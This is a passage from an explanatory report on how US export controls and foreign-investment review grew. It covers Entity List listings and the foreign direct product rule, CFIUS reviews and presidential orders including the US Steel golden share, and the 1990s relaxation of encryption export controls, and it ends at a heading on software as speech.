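Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to far more additions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *FY 2022 Annual Report* attributes 336 of that year's 463 additions to the invasion. Some of these parties were already restricted, as BIS had moved 45 Russian parties from its Military End-User List, which carries lighter restrictions. By 2024 officials were also targeting Russia's supply chain, listing 135 parties outside Russia for supporting its war effort, 59 of them Chinese, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2025), an annual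 count by the think tank Center for a New American Security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a quite different ground for listing in fiscal 2023. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign firms whose honesty it could not check, often because the local government will not schedule an inspection. BIS can now move such a firm to the Entity List if the delay goes on too long, so a company may be listed because of its government's conduct. The threat seems to have worked, as BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* credited this change and related enforcement policy with clearing the backlog of inspections in China.

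Lei and colleagues also used a language model to sort the official reasons for each listing. Weapons of mass destruction, the only ground in 1997, accounted for 13 per cent. Conventional military programmes made up 33 per cent, and semiconductors and advanced computing 8 per cent. The largest group, at 35 per cent, was evasion and supply-chain help, which covers firms that had supplied controlled goods to someone else. The model may have misclassified some cases, but the gaps are wide enough that errors are unlikely to change the order much, except perhaps between the top two.

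Listings for evasion mostly protect older restrictions, which matters when judging growth. Tenco Technology was listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name (Koren and Spicher 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

### The count by year

| Period | Additions | Counted by |
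|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | About 160 in all (implied) | Belfer Center |
| 2010–2020 | 832 in all | Belfer Center |
| 2017–2019 | 110 a year on average | CNAS |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 279 | BIS |
| 2022 | About 530 (implied) | CNAS |
| 2023 | 468 | CNAS |
| 2024 | 523 | CNAS |
| 2025 | 183 | CNAS |
| 2026, to 23 November | 7 | 日本時事新聞 |

The table has gaps at 1997 to 1999 and at 2021, and its rows overlap, so they should not be added together. The Belfer Center grouped subsidiaries under their parent companies, while CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) counted each listed subsidiary separately. The 2020 figure is from BIS's own report, as summarised in Global Sanctions' *BIS issues its annual report for FY 2020* (2021). Totals also vary with the counting method. MUFG's *Cumulative Entity List entries by country of origin* (2023) counted nearly 2,500 entries by July 2023 after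 removing duplicates, and BIS gave over 2,656 entries in 92 countries two months later.

Rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine explain the steep rise in additions after 2018 better than ECRA does. Congress passed that statute in 2018, but it mostly preserved powers BIS already had. Between 2022 and 2024 BIS listed an average of 243 Russian parties a year, nearly half of all additions. In 2025 it listed none, so total additions fell by about two thirds, though they stayed well above the 2017 to 2019 average.

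### Reaching goods made abroad

Until 2020 a listing mainly stopped American goods, and foreign goods with enough American content, from reaching the listed party. A foreign supplier using its own parts could usually keep supplying it. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, already covered some foreign-made goods, but only sensitive types made with particular American technology and bound for particular destinations.

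In August 2020 BIS dropped the limit on the type of product for Huawei. Foreign companies then needed a licence to sell Huawei almost anything made directly with certain American technology, or made in a plant whose essential equipment was made with that technology. Most chip factories use such equipment, so the change affected much of the world's electronics.

The 2020 rule applied even to hard disk drives that needed no licence for most customers. Seagate needed one to sell its drives to Huawei because its factories abroad coated the disks using machines that were products of controlled American technology. It kept shipping to Huawei after its two main competitors had stopped, and BIS fined it $300 million in April 2023. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software that two German subsidiaries had made for Huawei. Officials found that Bosch's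 small export control team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Huawei and its subsidiaries were the only listed parties under the rule in 2020. BIS then wrote a version for Russian and Belarusian military users and applied it to more than 250 listed parties in fiscal 2022. It also created a version for Chinese advanced computing. In December 2024, its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* set out another for 16 parties tied to chipmaking, nine newly listed and seven already listed. CNAS counted 105 Chinese parties that came under some version of the rule in 2024, 89 of them over Russia.

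The Huawei measure was a narrow first use, covering one group of targets on one stated ground. Within two years, its use had widened to new grounds, kinds of target and countries. Use has since dropped, to 14 parties between the start of Trump's second term and the end of 2025.

### The Affiliates Rule

For most of its history, the list applied only to the parties it named, so a listed firm could set up a subsidiary and buy through it. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have closed this gap by also covering companies at least half owned by listed parties. It counted indirect stakes and added together those of several listed parties, so a company in which three listed firms each held a fifth would be covered.

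The data firm WireScreen estimated that the number of Chinese parties under Entity List restrictions would rise from roughly 1,300 to over 20,000. The Chinese government retaliated with broad export controls on rare earths, the metals that car, chip and weapons makers depend on. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in October 2025, each side agreed to suspend its measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the restrictions would generally take effect 60 days after publication, but it suspended them after about six weeks. The rule therefore counts as an expansion on paper only. BIS did not withdraw the text, and it has left the public comments for a later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will come into force when the current stay ends on 10 January 2027.

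### The objection that BIS has gone beyond the statute

Critics of the foreign direct product rule argue that ECRA does not allow it in its post-2020 form. The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Critics read this as jurisdiction the country already had, which would mean BIS cannot extend it to a drive made in Asia merely because of the machine that coated the disk. They also point out that Congress linked the Entity List to weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, and wrote that controls the United States imposes alone should be limited to specific interests.

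International law is the other part of their case. American courts try to read unclear statutes consistently with international law, which lets a state regulate foreigners abroad to protect its own security. A ban on selling missile parts to a missile maker is easy to defend on that ground, but a ban on selling old laptops or robot vacuum cleaners to a commercial firm is harder. The bargain over the Affiliates Rule weakens the government's position, because officials had justified the rule on security grounds and then gave it up in return for supplies of metals.

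The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its answer on the text of the Act. When it extended the stay, it cited powers to control re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, to list foreign persons it finds to be a threat, and to restrict exports of any controlled item to them. It also cited a catch-all power to take other necessary steps that the law does not forbid. Congress expressly applied the controls to foreign persons as well as Americans. Officials defend the broader rules as a way to stop diversion, since ordinary goods can pass through several hands before reaching a weapons maker.

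No court has directly decided whether the post-2020 rule reaches too far. The nearest case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, in which a textile company challenged its listing over alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, in part because it read the catch-all power broadly. It also required a company to show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition, which is a very high standard.

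The critics' reading of the jurisdiction clause is fair, but they would probably lose under that standard, because Congress wrote no clear ban on controlling foreign-made goods. The government also has a stronger historical argument than it had in the tariff case, where no earlier President had claimed the power. Some form of the foreign direct product rule had existed for almost sixty years when Congress passed ECRA, though that history helps less with the 2020 version, which had no precedent. Foreign governments have no better route, because any ruling against the United States would stall at the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has no judges.

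### Thirteen months without an addition

On 8 October 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 29 entries to the Entity List, 19 under China, nine under Turkey and one under the United Arab Emirates (BIS, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). It made no further additions for 411 days. From 2018 to 2024 it had made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher, who found in late June 2026 that the gap was already the longest since 2008.

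On 18 June 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, that the committee had approved listing more than 100 companies that Commerce had not yet added. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and at least 75 were Chinese firms working on chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Reuters's sources attributed the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who they said feared escalating tensions with China. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used the list and other tools every day.

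The episode showed that a committee majority can approve a name, but the listing has no legal effect until Commerce publishes it, a step the voting rules leave out. Commerce, which chairs the committee, can therefore in practice block a listing the other members approved by not publishing it.

BIS ended the gap on 23 November 2026 by listing seven companies, three each in Malaysia and Singapore and one in Thailand. Three of the seven have "Megaspeed" in their names. BIS considered the companies likely to divert advanced computing items to unauthorised users, though it described no particular shipment. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) linked the move to a scandal involving the chip designer Nvidia. BIS applied the strict terms, requiring a licence for every item subject to the EAR and presuming denial. Four days earlier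 it had restricted exports of certain AI chips to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

### Did the power shrink?

If the power had shrunk, BIS would probably have removed firms from the list, approved more licences, or enforced old listings less. It removed one Chinese party on the day it suspended the Affiliates Rule, and in August 2026 it removed a Turkish company and two addresses of a Hong Kong firm. These are small changes to a list of thousands. According to BIS's figures, licences for listed companies became much scarcer in 2025. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and six of the seven export enforcement cases in 2026 up to late June concerned the Entity List.

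There is stronger evidence that officials held the power back to bargain with Beijing. They suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Chinese concessions, but they kept its text and had the names already approved for listing ready. When they resumed listing, none of the seven companies they added was under the China heading, and DeepSeek and CXMT were still not on the list.

Bargaining does not explain everything. BIS had regularly listed Turkish, Pakistani and Emirati firms until October 2025, and nothing in a truce with China obviously required it to stop. Many of the networks that supply Iran and Russia run through China, so officials may have found it hard to list their other members without the Chinese ones. Disruption at the agency is a simpler possible explanation. Miller & Chevalier point to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, and licensing also slowed. But Reuters's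 sources named Kessler's caution about China as the reason, so bargaining is more likely the main cause, with disruption adding to it.

During the halt, BIS added far fewer names to the list but kept every legal ground for listing and its extended reach over foreign goods, so the power did not contract on net. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Listed firms change names and find new intermediaries, so a list that officials do not update gradually stops covering the networks it was meant to block, even if the rules stay the same.

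## Reviews of foreign investment by CFIUS

CFIUS gained its powers mainly from four laws passed between 1988 and 2018, each after foreign purchases that alarmed members of Congress, whereas BIS widened the Entity List mostly through its own rules. Presidents have used the strongest power in these laws, prohibiting a deal, only eleven times since 1990. The committee now handles over 300 filings a year and was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions at the end of 2025.

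### From filing to outcome

A review normally begins when a foreign buyer and an American business notify CFIUS of their deal. They can send a full written notice or a declaration of no more than five pages. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file if the business makes certain critical technologies that need export licences, or if a foreign government is gaining a substantial interest in a business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations define critical technologies largely by reference to export control lists, so BIS can extend the duty to file by controlling a new technology, without any change to CFIUS's rules.

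Companies file voluntarily because CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closes, but can reopen a cleared one only in special circumstances, such as a false statement or a serious breach of conditions.

CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. A notice starts a 45-day review. An investigation of up to 45 more days normally follows if officials still have concerns, if a foreign government controls the buyer, or if the target business owns critical infrastructure. Officials can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. These deadlines are paused when Congress fails to fund the government. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted more than 120 days of such pauses across 2025 and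 early 2026, which is longer than the statute allows from notice to presidential decision.

If officials find a risk, they first look for conditions that would reduce it. The companies accept these in a mitigation agreement in return for clearance. They may have to keep certain technology away from the foreign owner, store data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, or guarantee supplies to the government. Member agencies then inspect the companies and can fine them for breaches.

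Companies that need more time to negotiate can ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. They did this with 51 notices from 2025. If no conditions would be adequate, or the companies refuse them, the companies usually abandon the deal. Steptoe's *Trump Blocks Lattice Semiconductor/Canyon Bridge Deal Following CFIUS Recommendation* noted in 2017 that no President had ever rejected a CFIUS recommendation to block a deal, so a buyer had little to gain by waiting for the order.

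### How the law widened

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing heavily in American securities. One aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). The committee could study investments but not stop them, and it met only ten times in its first five years.

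In the 1980s the Defense Department began asking CFIUS to review particular deals. Officials had no power to block them, so they had to improvise. When a Japanese firm bid for a specialty steel producer in 1983, the department classified the metals the company made, and the bidder withdrew. In 1985 another Japanese firm bought a maker of military ball bearings after promising to maintain production, which was in effect an early mitigation agreement.

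In 1987 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu dropped its bid for the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor after officials objected. Members of Congress worried that the government could stop such a takeover only by declaring a national emergency or by invoking antitrust, environmental or securities law. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the President prohibit a foreign takeover if there is credible evidence of a threat to national security and other laws are inadequate.

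The Reagan administration opposed the proposal for three years. Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill that contained it, partly because the proposal originally covered threats to "essential commerce" as well as national security. Congress removed the phrase "essential commerce" and left "national security" undefined. Reagan then assigned the reviews of deals to CFIUS, which the amendment did not mention.

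The Byrd amendment of 1992 followed an attempt by Thomson-CSF, a company controlled by the French state, to buy the missile business of the American firm LTV. Congress again initiated the change, which required an investigation when a buyer acts for a foreign government and the deal could affect national security. CFIUS interpreted the second condition as leaving it some discretion. In 2006, Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, sought to buy operations at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase after a 30-day review without an investigation, although many members of Congress thought the amendment required one.

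After a public outcry, Dubai Ports World sold the American operations, and members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills. In late 2006, before Congress had finished legislating, the administration cleared the merger of the French company Alcatel with the American company Lucent on the condition that CFIUS could reopen the case if the companies materially broke their agreement. Until then, businesses had treated clearance as final. In 2007 Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which established the committee in statute and extended the definition of national security to cover homeland security and critical infrastructure. The House passed its version 423 to 0.

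The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) followed several years of Chinese purchases of technology companies. Senators from both parties introduced it, and the Trump administration supported it. CFIUS could previously review only deals that could give a foreigner control. FIRRMA added minority stakes in sensitive businesses if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical information or a say in certain decisions. It also added deals for land near military bases, ports and airports, and made some filings mandatory. Under the 2020 regulations, "sensitive personal data" includes health, financial and location data held on more than a million people.

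The executive had already treated personal data as a security matter under the older control test. In 2019 CFIUS objected to a Chinese company's ownership of the dating app Grindr, and the company agreed to sell without a presidential order. Officials also extended the reach of the 2018 Act after it passed. The Treasury decided in 2022 that it had no jurisdiction over a Chinese firm's purchase of land near an air force base in North Dakota, and it later added more bases to its list of sites near which land purchases can be reviewed.

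### Reviews and conditions

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | – | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | – | 172 | 74 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 113 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 130 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 128 | 57 | 0 |
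| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

The figures come from CFIUS, which assigns a presidential decision to the year the review began. They count a deal again each time the parties refile, which inflates the totals for the most difficult cases. In 2025 investors from China filed the most notices, but when CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led.

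CFIUS received 918 notices between October 1988 and December 1994, or about 147 a year, according to *Foreign Investments*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Only 15 led to an investigation, under 2 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in 2025. Part of the increase is due to the 2007 Act, which requires investigations of many deals that involve foreign governments or critical infrastructure.

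CFIUS filings have not grown steadily since FIRRMA. Notices have fallen by more than a quarter from their 2022 peak. Declarations also fell between 2021 and 2023, so they have not simply replaced notices. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of its 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Only 51 of the 140 were mandatory, which suggests that many companies use declarations as an easy way to get protection from later review.

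CFIUS attached conditions to 25 of the notices from 2025, or 12 per cent. Fifteen of these were cleared with a mitigation agreement. Most of the others involved temporary measures, or conditions on deals that the parties were abandoning. Agreements accumulate because most stay in force for years, but the total may have stopped growing. During 2025 CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions and adopted 18 new agreements. Its agencies made 40 inspection visits, down from the 79 that Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* reported for 2024.

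Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes part of the drop in mitigation to the funding lapses, and notes that fewer agreements also fit the administration's policy of speeding up investment. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) caution that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how long deals actually took because of the lapses. One disrupted year can't show whether officials have begun to impose conditions less often.

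### Eleven presidential orders

| Date | Buyer and target | Main concern | Months since last order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1990 | CATIC (China), aircraft parts maker MAMCO | Technology that would otherwise need an export licence | – |
| Sep 2012 | Ralls (Chinese-owned), four Oregon wind farms | Sites near a military facility | 271 |
| Dec 2016 | Grand Chip (China), US business of chip equipment maker Aixtron | Chipmaking knowledge | 51 |
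| Sep 2017 | Canyon Bridge (Chinese-backed), chipmaker Lattice | Chip supply and government use of its products | 9 |
| Mar 2018 | Broadcom (Singapore), chipmaker Qualcomm | American lead in mobile networks | 6 |
| Mar 2020 | Shiji (China), hotel software firm StayNTouch | Hotel guests' data | 24 |
| Aug 2020 | ByteDance (China), video app Musical.ly | Users' data | 5 |
| May 2024 | MineOne (Chinese-owned), land in Wyoming | Site near a nuclear missile base | 45 |
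| Jan 2025 | Nippon Steel (Japan), US Steel | Domestic steel supply | 8 |
| Jul 2025 | Suirui (China), display maker Jupiter Systems | Use in military and infrastructure systems | 6 |
| Jan 2026 | HieFo (controlled by a Chinese citizen), chip business of Emcore | Know-how and loss of chip supply | 6 |

More than 22 years passed between the first and second orders. GAO counted two presidential decisions between 1997 and 2005, but both must have let the deal proceed, because no President prohibited one in that period. From December 2016, Presidents issued nine orders in just over nine years. The median gap between orders across the whole list is eight and a half months.

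Under the ten-year rule, the power to prohibit deals does not count as having expanded. The MAMCO order was a narrow first use, and no President issued another before February 2000. As with the Entity List, the power grew after the window closed. Later orders extended it from the transfer of aircraft technology to new grounds and kinds of target, including wind farms, personal data, land and steel. Nine of the eleven buyers had Chinese owners or backers.

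The government never enforced two of the orders. One concerned Musical.ly, the app that ByteDance merged into TikTok, and the other concerned US Steel.

CFIUS stops more deals than Presidents do. In seven cases in 2025, the parties abandoned their deals because officials could find no adequate conditions or because the parties would not accept them. Presidents prohibited two of the deals that CFIUS began reviewing that year. In 2021, a buyer backed by the Chinese investment firm Wise Road abandoned its purchase of the chipmaker Magnachip after the committee objected, according to Linklaters' *Lessons from Recent Decisions by US Foreign Investment Authorities*. In the ten years to 2025, Presidents made nine decisions out of 2,263 notices, or about one for every 250.

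The newest order shows that a President can act on a small deal well after the purchase. HieFo bought Emcore's chip business in April 2024 for $2.92 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026). HieFo was not required to file and did not, but the Treasury team that looks for unreported deals found the purchase. Twenty months after the purchase, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business within 180 days. The Treasury cited access to Emcore's know-how and the risk that the company's indium phosphide chips would go to customers abroad, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026).

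The same team sifted through thousands of possible cases in 2025, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

### US Steel and the golden share

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, as did both Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the 2024 election year. CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation and left the decision to President Biden. He prohibited the deal in January 2025, and the companies sued.

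In April 2025 President Trump told CFIUS to review Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel again, and in June he allowed it on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel completed the purchase that month and promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028.

The government also received a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions without a matching stake in the business. US Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, reincorporate abroad, move production or jobs out of the country, or cut the promised investment. The government also chooses one director, and these rights have no end date. The administration reportedly relied on them within months. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the Commerce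 Secretary objected.

Mitigation agreements usually limit what a foreign owner can access, but the golden share gives officials a continuing say in how the company runs its business, including decisions that would raise few security questions at an American-owned steelmaker. The administration has a reasonable legal defence for part of this arrangement, because the statute allows any agreement or condition that mitigates a security risk and lists domestic production for defence among the factors that CFIUS weighs. That defence justifies a say over closing a mill much better than a say over changing the company's name. In 1988 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to drop "essential commerce" from the bill so that reviews would not become a tool of economic policy.

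No court has reviewed the arrangement, because the companies that could have challenged it accepted it to get their deal approved. It is the first use of a new kind of condition, and it is not yet clear whether its use will expand.

### *Ralls v. CFIUS*

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first notifying CFIUS. CFIUS ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls sued, arguing that the government had not shown it the evidence behind the decision.

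In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. The court held that before taking property in this way, the government must tell the owner what it proposes to do, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the owner respond. Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and did not keep the wind farms.

Suirui later cited the ruling in its defense. It had bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without telling CFIUS, which asked for a filing only in 2024. Officials found that a company on an American list of Chinese military firms indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. Suirui missed that deadline and a later one, and in February 2026 the Justice Department sued, the first time it had asked a court to enforce such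 an order.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), Suirui argued that CFIUS had given it only a summary of the evidence. The government replied that the company could not raise that defence in a district court. On 26 May the judge rejected the government's argument but still ruled against Suirui, finding that the committee's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence behind them. The judge did not have to decide whether the evidence was convincing, since both sides accepted that courts cannot review the President's findings. The judge also put Jupiter under a court-appointed receiver while the case continued.

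*Ralls* changed CFIUS's procedures more than its powers. Buyers now get reasons and a chance to respond before they lose a business, which may help them correct mistakes or propose better conditions. The ruling does not limit which deals count as a threat.

### Legislated growth

Supporters of CFIUS can argue that, unlike emergency powers, it grew because Congress chose to expand it, and the record mostly supports them. Each of the four laws followed a public debate about actual deals, and Congress wrote the 1988 law partly so that a President could stop a takeover without declaring an emergency. Congress sometimes narrowed proposals, as when it removed "essential commerce". Under FIRRMA, the Treasury exempted some close allies' investors from parts of the expanded reviews. Congress also legislated on outbound investment, and the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program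 Regulations* (2026) proposes detailed rules under that recent statute.

Powers that Congress expands deliberately can still grow in only one direction. None of the four laws narrowed the kinds of deal CFIUS may examine, and statutes don't need yearly renewal. Congress also legislated after alarming cases, when members had little reason to ask whether existing powers were enough.

The executive filled in much of the detail between laws, including the clause allowing it to reopen cleared deals, the treatment of data in the Grindr case and the list of military bases. Congress left room for this by never defining national security. The committee sends Congress an annual report and certifies that cleared deals raise no unresolved concerns, so Congress can see some of the results. But most of the agreements companies make to get their deals approved are confidential, and companies seeking approval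 rarely challenge the terms.

The golden share is the hardest case to justify by congressional consent. Congress authorised conditions in broad terms, but it did not debate whether a President should hold a permanent veto over a steelmaker's business decisions. The President could also veto a bill forbidding such arrangements, just as a President can veto a resolution to end an emergency.

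## Encryption export controls and their relaxation

The Clinton administration gave up most of the export controls on encryption between 1998 and 2000 by rewriting its own rules, although it had been trying to extend them in 1996. Congress passed no law to loosen these controls, whereas it passed four laws that enlarged CFIUS's powers.

### A munition with civilian customers

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. The State Department therefore put all cryptography, whatever its purpose, on the Munitions List, which covers arms that need an export licence. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

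Civilians began to need encryption in the 1970s, when computers started exchanging data. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. The NSA tried to restrain this research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk.

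The government had more success controlling products. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this suited commercial software badly because approval could take weeks or months and a company selling through resellers often did not know the final customer. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

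The controls also weakened the encryption sold in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions of a product that had to work together was expensive. Selling a stronger version at home would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

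In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. That length became the usual limit for mass-market software.

### What a longer key costs an attacker

A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will on average find the right one after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

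| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 92 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The search speed is that of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possible keys, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. No budget would have been enough to break a 128-bit key. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, 128-bit keys would take 108 years to become as cheap to break as 56-bit keys were in 1998.

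Cryptographers had warned about short keys before anyone built the machine. In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $400 chip card could find a 40-bit key in five hours, at a cost of about eight cents a key. Finding a DES key would take a year and a half with $10,000 of such chips, but only three hours for a company that spent $300,000 on custom ones. They recommended at least 75 bits immediately, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reported that the software industry had paid for the study, but the 1998 machine confirmed its warning about DES.

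The 40-bit limit also caused problems for the NSA. Its interception equipment had to select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and could no longer do so if enough people used even weak encryption. Diffie and Landau doubt that the compromise pleased either side.

### Clipper and key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt the chip owner's communications. The government adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994, but companies did not have to use it and few did. Later that year Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that users could make the chip encrypt without giving investigators a usable key.

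In September 1996 John Deutch, the director of the CIA, wrote to President Clinton that there were no domestic controls on encryption and that export controls were "our principal lever", because companies wanted products that worked worldwide. In his memoranda, published with Deutch (1996), *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, he suggested letting companies export 56-bit DES products for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. In key recovery, a trusted third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority.

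The Justice Department thought companies would not keep their promises. It wanted a law that, after two years, would ban imports of encryption without key recovery and possibly ban its manufacture and sale in the United States. Deutch rejected a mandatory system because he did not believe legislators would adopt one. The White House science office worried instead that the government would find it hard to withdraw permission for 56-bit exports. Deutch also decided against doing nothing, partly because Congress might then pass a law lifting the controls. Vice President Gore asked for stricter terms, so the initial permission would last six months and each extension would depend on a progress report.

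The administration announced the offer on 1 October 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS) rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) required manufacturers to submit a business and marketing plan, and officials would judge their good faith by factors such as the scale of their key recovery research. Officials said they had no plans to control domestic sales. But a company that accepted the offer had to invest in a type of product that the government wanted Americans to use too, so the export rule had become a way to influence the domestic market. The grounds for the controls had also widened from foreign intelligence to include police access.

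The same rule moved commercial encryption to Commerce, which industry had wanted because licensing there was faster and more predictable. Deutch called the move a "carrot". Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), kept the controls much stricter than those on other dual-use goods. It rested partly on IEEPA, as the rest of the EAR did at the time, and gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. It also exempted encryption from the procedures that required officials to consider whether buyers could get similar products abroad, on the ground that the answer would reveal classified information. An accompanying memorandum provided for encryption to return to the Munitions List if a new export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

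### The retreat

The key recovery plan lasted less than two years. On 16 September 1998 the administration announced that it would relax the rules, and it did so on 31 December, the last day of the offer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) dropped the requirements for business plans and progress reviews. Companies could export most 56-bit products after a technical review, except to seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism. They could export products with keys of any length to some customers, including American companies' foreign subsidiaries and, in certain countries, insurers, hospitals and online merchants. Merchants could use strong encryption to take orders and payments but not for general messaging.

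By then customers expected 128-bit keys, which required almost no extra computing, so the 56-bit concession satisfied few of them. The administration still hoped to keep limits on strong encryption with other countries' help. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was spying to help its companies, and European governments became more interested in strong encryption than in restricting it.

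Gore announced the main change on 16 September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to anyone outside the seven countries except governments, and could sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments too. A company could ship 30 days after submitting a product for review unless officials told it otherwise, instead of waiting for approval. Programmers could post free source code on the internet if they sent the agency the address or a copy.

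The European Union went further that June, freeing encryption exports among its members and to close partners. The administration did the same for those countries on 17 July. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

Later amendments mostly cut paperwork. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2010), companies no longer had to submit less sensitive products for review, but they had to register and file an annual report classifying their own products. In 2021 BIS dropped the annual report for most mass-market products, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*.

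### Software as speech

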